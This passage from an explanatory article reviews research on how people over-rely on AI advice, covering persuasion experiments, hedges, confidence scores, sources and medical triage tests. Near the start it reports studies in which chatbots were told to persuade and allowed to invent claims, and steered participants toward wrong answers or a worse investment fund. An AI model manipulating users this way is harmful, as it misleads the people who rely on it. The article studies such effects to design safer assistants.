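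Reliability affected how often participants followed GPT-5's advice far more than how often they followed human advice. In the fifth conversation, they followed a reliable GPT-5 90% of the time and a half-reliable one 55% of the time. They followed reliable human advisers 51% of the time and half-reliable ones 45% of the time, a difference that wasn't significant.

The fifth conversation also gives both rates for each kind of adviser, because half of the advice was correct:

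| Adviser | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 37% |
| Human | 65% | 67% |

On these figures, GPT-5 helped people more than the other kind of adviser did when it was right, and it hurt them more when it was wrong. If both advisers were equally accurate, GPT-5 would leave people with more right answers only if it was right in more than about 70% of disagreements. This is a rough estimate, since the advantage of true over false advice didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of adviser.

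The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and on 48% of trials they had to argue against their own earlier answer. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over an expert they know, such as their accountant. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that an adviser is an AI from the effect of better arguments.

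Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of investment choices, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two fictional index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome, so disclosing a conflict of interest may give users little protection.

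Jones and colleagues told their assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instructions and may back down or admit doubt when a user objects, so the percentages probably overstate how often people would abandon a right answer because an ordinary assistant mistakenly disagreed.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

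The switching and resistance rates assume that users start with an answer, but people often ask an assistant because they don't have one. For these users, the sensible response to unreliable advice is to keep saying "I don't know".

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would nearly always be wrong.

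In the versions with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
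| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Participants had to request the advice in Studies 1 to 3 and saw it automatically in Study 4, but this made little difference. Without money at stake, people with AI were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They also gave about 89 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 45 for people without AI. Some people with AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

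They were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which AI advice that contradicted their judgement was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected it. The difference is likely because the participants in this experiment had already formed a judgement, while most people have no firm memory of a minor detail in a film. An assistant may create the most false confidence in people who know least about the question.

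Financial incentives led people with access to AI to request advice less often (4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 in Study 3) and to give more correct answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

The study was designed so that the advice was wrong, so these results don't measure the net effect of using AI. This design means people can't have been sensibly deferring to a reliable source, but it also removes nearly all the benefit a source can offer. If people who received correct advice answered 90% of such questions correctly, access to AI would raise accuracy once the model was right about 23% of the time. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed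 on the hardest question but were often right about the others.

We also don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" just as readily if the advice were usually correct. Doing so would often be reasonable, but it would be dangerous when the advice is wrong, because a wrong answer looks just as fluent and the user no longer notices that they have no knowledge of their own to support it.

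### How far the results apply to daily use

Many participants in these experiments were psychology students or people recruited through paid online panels. They spent a few minutes on questions somebody else had chosen, and had little to lose. At home, people choose what to ask, can look elsewhere, and may care a lot about the result. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants checked the advice against another source.

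The assistants were also wrong far more often than a current product is on everyday questions. People may look harder for errors once they have seen several, or stop looking when they have seen none for weeks. A test in which half the advice is wrong can't show which of these habits users have developed with their own assistant.

None of the experiments compared expert and non-expert users, so they don't show that prompting skill makes people better at resisting wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, but that trait is different from prompting skill.

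*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and researchers can't calculate a switching rate without one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people seek such advice, using about 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories. They found that participants increasingly handed over personal judgements and decisions to AI, often without being aware of it, and some were unhappy when they saw the analysis. The sample is small, but it covers real use over time, which a laboratory test doesn't. Unlike such a test, though, logs rarely show what someone believed before asking.

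### A test protocol

A team can combine the strengths of these experiments in a test of its own product. For the tax helper, it could work like this:

1. **Write 24 questions with known answers.** A tax adviser checks them, and a pilot group answers them without help. The team keeps questions that about half the pilot group gets right, so that the test produces enough cases of both kinds.
2. **Plant errors in six of the 24 answers.** These should resemble mistakes that the adviser has found in the helper's real answers, such as treating an employee as self-employed. The error should be equally fluent and no easier to spot than the real ones. Different participants should get the errors on different questions.
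3. **Record an answer before the advice.** Participants write down their answer or "I don't know", and rate their confidence. They then use the helper and answer again. They can also say that they would check with someone before filing, which the team counts separately from accepting or rejecting the advice.
4. **Attach a real consequence.** A correct final answer might earn 50 cents and a wrong one lose 50 cents from a bonus, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know".
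5. **Randomly give half the participants feedback.** They see the correct answer after each question. The others don't, which is closer to real tax returns, where an error may come to light months later or never.
6. **Repeat the test over three weekly sessions of eight questions, with two errors in each.** In the last session, nobody gets feedback. This shows whether what people learned about the helper lasts once the corrections stop.

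The helper makes two errors per session, and half the people start with the right answer, so each person gives an average of one case per session in which they start right and the helper is wrong. Each person also gives an average of three cases in which they start wrong and the helper is right. To detect a rise in resistance from 30% to 45% in the last session, the team needs about 160 cases in each group where people start right and the helper is wrong. That requires about 160 people per group, or perhaps 200 to allow for dropouts.

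Two extra groups make the results easier to interpret. One answers every question twice without the helper, to show how often people change their minds anyway. The other sees the helper's answer immediately, as users normally would. Comparing this group's final accuracy with the main group's would show whether writing down an answer first makes people more careful.

The team should also measure prompting skill beforehand, using the trip-planning exercise described earlier, and report both rates separately for expert and non-expert users. It should collect satisfaction and trust ratings at the end of each session so that they can't influence the answers. The team should never plant errors in the live product, and it should tell participants at the start that some advice may be wrong. After the last session, it should give them all the correct answers so that nobody uses a planted error in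 a real tax return.

The final step is to adjust the results for how often the real helper is wrong, since the test includes more errors than normal use. Suppose design A has a switching rate of 0.8 and a resistance rate of 0.3, while design B has rates of 0.7 and 0.5. In real use, the helper is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements. Rejecting correct advice costs the user $50 on average, and accepting wrong advice costs $500.

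| Per 100 disagreements | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 75 | 68 |
| Correct advice rejected | 18 | 27 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 | 5 |
| Total cost to users | $4,400 | $3,850 |

Design A leads to more right answers, but design B harms users less because it prevents two of the more serious mistakes. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, design A would be better.

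## Showing users how far to rely on an answer

If a test like this shows that users accept too many wrong answers, the team can change how the assistant presents its answers, for instance by adding hedges, sources or warnings. Getting users to doubt mainly the wrong answers is much harder than making them doubt every answer a little more.

Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

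| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Accepts 70% of everything, because every answer carries a hedge | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Doubts selectively | 70 | 8 | 82 |

If an assistant hedges every answer, the user avoids four wrong answers but loses 16 right ones. Expressing doubt selectively lets the user avoid ten wrong answers while losing two right ones.

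Blanket doubt looks better when errors are serious. If accepting a wrong answer costs $500 and rejecting a right one costs $50, the user with no caution loses $9,400, the one with blanket doubt loses $8,200, and the one with selective doubt loses $4,500.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

A model often has some information about which of its answers are likely to be right, but little of it reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap by comparing the models' confidence with people's estimates. The confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o came from the probabilities the models gave to their own answers. The estimates came from 122 people, who read the models' explanations without seeing those probabilities and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

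The AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, and the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), calls this difference the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap, as readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

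In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested are old, and the researchers chose many questions that the models found hard, so current users may not overestimate accuracy by as much. But length is still a poor guide to accuracy, and assistants still write long answers.

A friendly manner also wins trust. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to the Penn State news story *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry,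 2026). Making the assistant curt is probably impractical, since complaints led OpenAI to make GPT-5 warmer.

### Hedged wording

The simplest signal is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such phrases on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the system hedged a random half of its answers, using the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems").

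| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI still did at least as well as any other group, which isn't surprising given how often the system was wrong.

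Random hedges helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check the answers, which can reveal errors. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges).

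How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates for many such phrases, including 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" to differ by 32 points, so a team should pick three or four phrases, test how users interpret them, and have the assistant use only those.

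Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence. Readers estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A hedge is much more useful if the assistant also suggests what the user can do about the doubt.

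### Confidence has to track accuracy

Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. The assistant hedges 20 answers, and users accept 30% of the hedged answers and 90% of the others. If 14 of the hedged answers are wrong, users correctly accept or reject about 79 answers, compared with 74 without hedges. If the assistant picks the 20 at random, on average only four of them will be wrong, and the number of correct decisions falls to about 67.

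When both kinds of mistake cost the same, hedges help only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. With the $500 and $50 costs above, it is enough if more than one in 11 is wrong. (This assumes that users either accept or reject an answer. If they can check it cheaply, the hedge can be less accurate.)

Models' spontaneous hedges are not a very reliable sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. At those rates, an assistant that gets 80 of 100 answers right would hedge about nine of the right answers and five of the wrong ones, leaving 15 wrong answers unhedged. Only 36% of its hedged answers would be wrong, which is too few to make them worth checking for everyday questions, but enough when a mistake would be serious.

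An assistant's stated confidence can also be right on average without helping users decide which answers to doubt. For example, an assistant that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80% sure" to every answer.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how people react when a model hedges in the wrong places. Their 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose one from 24 similar pieces. Most participants couldn't see the chosen piece and had to judge the choice from the model's message.

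| What the message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original words | 79% | 78% |
| The same, plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The researchers placed the hedges in the third row using their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which a real product wouldn't have. The last row shows the realistic version, where the hedges are based on the model's own uncertainty. On these moves, that uncertainty separated right from wrong no better than chance. Compared with the description alone, the model's hedges made people reject many more right moves and only a few more wrong ones.

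Nearly random hedges helped in the medical experiment but did harm here. One likely reason is that people in the medical experiment could look up the answer, while people judging the puzzle could only guess.

The exact description is more practical because it required no estimate of confidence, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. This supports having the tax helper state the facts behind each figure. It would say "I've deducted $900, which is 60% of $1,500, because you're self-employed" instead of "I've added your laptop".

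A team can estimate a model's confidence by reading the probabilities the model gave to its words, asking the model for a number, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1's word probabilities implied 97% confidence in moves that were right 53% of the time. Asking it to state its confidence in each piece brought the average down to 55%, but the stated figures separated right from wrong hardly any better than the word probabilities did (an AUC of 0.65 compared with 0.64).

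Similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely increased the models' stated uncertainty, because the models often chose the wrong piece with high confidence. An assistant might confuse two tax forms with similar names in the same way. Because a confidence signal that works for trivia may fail for tax, a team should have specialists mark a few hundred real answers in each subject and count how many of the low-confidence ones are wrong.

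### Confidence scores and highlighted words

A number such as "93% confident" depends on the same estimate as a phrase would, though it looks more precise. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues (2023) in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. Users can't learn much from a score that is nearly always high.

Confidence scores from different models are also hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the stated confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent was 93% confident that it was carbon, and another was 87% confident that it was nitrogen, the right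 answer. A product that switches between models could have the same problem, even though its users think they are using a single assistant.

Users also need something they can do when a confidence score is low. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier research by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. But they made no better decisions, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

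A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background behind uncertain words. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

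| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, possibly because the unmarked words looked more reliable by comparison, and there was no sign that people became more selective. The marks may also have reflected uncertainty about wording rather than facts. A model can give "often" and "usually" similar probabilities when either would be correct, and it can give a false date a high probability. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

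The diagram instead led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. That may be partly true, but people chose fairly well which searches to skip. With the diagram, they searched for only 16% of the questions the AI answered correctly and 34% of those it got wrong. They also accepted no more wrong answers than people without a display.

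The participants were mostly graduates and more than half used language models daily, so people with less experience might find these displays harder to interpret. A team that marks doubtful passages should mark whole claims and give a reason, such as "I couldn't confirm this deadline".

### Sources and explanations

Links to sources let users check an answer without trusting the model's own confidence estimate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional assistant. Half of its answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with three links. In the last column of the table, I apply the experiment's acceptance rates to an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

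| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 58 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 66 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 65 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 69 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With an assistant that is usually right, this leads to more correct decisions overall, but also slightly more accepted errors. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding sources to an explanation also helped, but people shown both still accepted 77% of the wrong answers.

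The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot. Wrong answers often seemed more plausible than right ones, so people would probably accept wrong answers less often on everyday questions.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't click. Some of this difference may come from who chose to click. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a fake or irrelevant link could lead people to trust an answer more than they should. Showing the supporting sentence from the source next to each claim would save users from opening a page and searching it, and would make it easier to notice when the source doesn't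 support the claim.

Explanations can help if they contain something the reader can check. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the explanations were inconsistent, so the result may depend on those particular questions. A product should look for such contradictions and correct them before the user sees the answer. If it can't tell which statement is wrong, it should point out the conflict.

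In the quiz tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted superficial features, such as quotations, which were not the features that predicted a correct answer.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When answers had no sources, participants in Theta's experiment said they would ask a follow-up question after 28% of right answers with an explanation, compared with 71% of right answers without one. Fewer questions are a good result only when the answer is right, and the drop was almost as large for wrong answers.

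Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should verify what AI systems produce instead of trying to earn trust with explanations added afterwards. They note that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. That matters less to ordinary users than whether they can check the explanation. The proposal also relies on specialists to verify the output. A company can hire specialists to test its assistant before launch, but someone who asks it a tax question at home has no specialist to check the answer.

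### General warnings

Many assistants display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". The notice is accurate and easy to add, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't help people decide which ones to doubt. In the Penn State experiment, a small warning icon alone wasn't enough to reduce trust in false health claims.

A more ambitious option is to show people an AI system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, they got one of five introductions:

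- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of uncertain predictions
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot

After each case, people rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with the AI's actual performance. Examples alone made little difference. People who saw the demonstration of limits differed from those who saw no examples, but only on some measures. Nobody's judgement clearly improved over the 15 cases, which fits the evidence that people learn little about reliability without feedback.

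The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Part of the 31% is arithmetic, because someone who rates every system at 70% will be close if it did well and far off if it did badly. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the demonstration would have changed what people did about a worrying mole.

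Warning users about a specific limit when it applies seems more promising than a general introduction. For example, when someone enters foreign income, a tax assistant could warn that it hasn't been tested on that.

### Verification tools and thinking first

The Penn State experiment also tested buttons that let people check whether evidence supported the assistant's claim. Some participants had to click the button before continuing. For others it was optional, and nearly half of them used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were less likely to accept the false claims.

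People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the button may not have caused all of their doubt. Every answer in the experiment was false, so any extra doubt looked like an improvement. A team still has to find out whether its button reduces trust in correct answers. The check also needs a source other than the model itself.

Users who check an answer can still get it wrong. One participant in the study of uncertainty displays reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. A good tool should therefore help users check by finding the relevant rule and showing it next to the claim.

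Another approach is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The quiz tournaments worked this way, and players rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7% of cases). They more often failed to switch from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion (3.9%). Teams did worst when one of their two AI agents agreed with their wrong first answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

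These players were skilled and had opinions worth defending. Many non-expert users have no answer of their own, and making them guess might only leave them attached to a mistake. Asking them for a fact they know is better. If the tax helper asks "How many days a week do you use the laptop for work?" before it shows the deduction, the user has something to compare the result with.

### Choosing signals

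The right combination depends on the stakes and on whether the team has shown that its model's confidence tracks accuracy. Exact descriptions, sources and independent checks are the safer place to start because, unlike hedges, scores and highlights, they don't need that evidence.

| Signal | Low stakes: which film to watch | High stakes: filing a tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Only for a specific doubt | In the first person, beside the doubtful figure, with a next step |
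| Confidence score | None | None, unless tests show that low scores pick out errors |
| Highlighting | None | Whole claims that the assistant couldn't confirm |
| Sources | One tap away | The supporting sentence beside each important claim |
| Explanation | A line or two | The facts and sums behind the result, kept short |
| Warning | A general notice | A specific limit, shown when it applies |
| Verification tool | Optional | Required before filing |
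| Thinking first | None | Ask for a fact the user knows before showing the result |

A tax helper should use everything in the right-hand column only for lines of a return where a mistake would be expensive, because doing so for every line would exhaust the user. For the laptop, it might write: "I've deducted $900, which is 60% of $1,500. I'm not sure about the 60%, because your diary covers only March. Does the rest of the year look the same?"

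The team should add one signal at a time and run the test from the previous section with and without it. A signal that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally may still be worthwhile just before someone files a tax return, but the team should remove it from film recommendations.

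## Testing with the questions lay people ask about health

The format of a test can change its result a great deal. In one study, six models were given the same four descriptions of emergencies and appeared to miss 17% or 50% of them, depending on the wording of the messages and the kind of answer requested. Many people now rely on chatbots for health advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

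Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An assistant under-triages when it advises less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triages when it advises more urgent care than they need.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They collected 960 answers by sending ChatGPT Health each of the 60 descriptions 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

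Three doctors used medical guidelines to set the right level of care for each case: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24–48 hours (C) or go to the emergency room now (D). In half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The messages to ChatGPT Health looked like a form, with labelled lines for symptoms and history. They included instructions to use only the information given and to choose one letter, even if the assistant would normally ask a question first.

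ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, choosing C each time. It also rated 64.8% of the cases in which the patient could have stayed at home as more urgent than they were.

The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers about these four. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 17%.

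Ramaswamy and colleagues had a good reason to report the two groups separately. The added emergencies have unmistakable signs, while the first two require judging how the illness will progress, and people may most need advice in such cases. But a rate based on two illnesses can't be generalised to emergencies as a whole.

The study also found that, among people who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% when the message included measurements and 95% when it did not. Few people have blood test results when they ask about a symptom, so the second figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

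OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A reviewer had raised a similar objection before publication and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied in the published review file that limiting answers to a single letter makes the scoring reproducible, and they added a limitation saying that free answers might contain more conditional advice. They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete information. Their results for emergencies don't support this, since under-triage was lower without measurements (47%) than with them (56%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

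### Changing the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection twice and got opposite results (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026).

A March 2026 study tested five leading models on 17 new scenarios, each in two versions. One version kept the main restrictions of the original test, which required the model to choose a letter, use only what the message contained and ask no questions. The other was written like a patient's message and let the model answer freely. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages (p = 0.015). Some models that had chosen a letter for too low a level of urgency recommended the emergency department when they could answer in their own words.

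That comparison changed several things at once, including the wording, the measurements, the system prompt and the form of the answer. It also used scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. So in a revision published in October, the researchers tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 descriptions, and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. A doctor checked the rewritten messages, and two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

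| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct level, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers did about 3 points worse than the original format (p = 0.020). Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural messages restore performance. They also changed the title, which originally gave the format, "not model capability", as the cause of poor performance.

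All the answers behind the 50% were scored C, and none were scored as less urgent. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically named the likely problem and told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now and be seen the same day. They also told the patient to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judge models scored only the main recommendation, so many of these answers were scored C. When the same message asked for a letter, all 12 answers were scored D.

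A doctor who reviewed two of the disputed emergency answers considered both safe, but that is very little evidence. The safety of such an answer also depends on what the patient does with it, which neither a letter nor a judge's label can show. A patient who checks their blood sugar and finds it high will go to the emergency department, but one who stops reading at "get seen today" may book an appointment for late afternoon.

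About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test with only one message treats these first replies as final.

The correct answers are also in some doubt. The reviewing doctor didn't agree that the asthma case had to be a D, and on a set of mostly difficult answers, the doctor chose an accepted level less than half the time. The three doctors in the original study had agreed closely with one another, but they had worked from the same guidelines.

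A follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), examined the internal signals of several models that anyone can download. Signals linked to medical concepts responded to the patient's story in both formats but were inactive at the point where the model chose its answer letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model produces its answer more than how it reads the case.

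These results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces, not the product itself, which seems to have run on a small model, GPT-5 mini. Even in the original format, the six models sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency room in only 4 of 12 answers, so that weakness isn't unique to ChatGPT Health. Still, the 51.6% figure isn't a good estimate of how often the product fails people in an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly to the new results.

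A test of the model alone can also miss failures in the product around it. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone may be at risk of suicide. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained no test results, but never when the message included normal results. Testers couldn't have found this through a programming interface, which doesn't show the banner.

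### Questions from a search engine

Doctors had written or checked all of those messages. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) instead collected 222 questions from a search engine's lists of commonly searched questions, such as "How do you fix numbness?" and "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" All asked for advice on diagnosis or treatment. In late 2024, the researchers typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of four chatbots.

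Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than a specialist would have written, and unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5% unsafe. Meta's Llama did worst, with 43.2% problematic and 13% unsafe. GPT-4o's answers were also unsafe 13% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had problematic rates between Claude's and Llama's. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates aren't a guide to current assistants.

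The scoring rules are still useful for designing a test. The doctors could mark an answer as problematic if the chatbot hadn't asked an important question. For example, a chatbot might assume, without asking, that someone who mentions "period bleeding" hasn't been through menopause. In the ChatGPT Health test, the assistant was told not to ask questions, so that test couldn't measure whether it would ask when it should.

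Only one doctor rated the answers to each question, so the study can't show how often another doctor would have disagreed. The study also stopped after the chatbot's first reply. A chatbot that asked a good question avoided one criticism, but nobody checked whether it would use the user's answer well.

### When facts arrive in stages

Hua and colleagues tested whether models give advice at the right time. They turned medical conversations and written questions into 500 cases in which the patient reveals facts in up to three stages. After each stage, the model has to ask for more information, suggest care at home, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient for urgent care.

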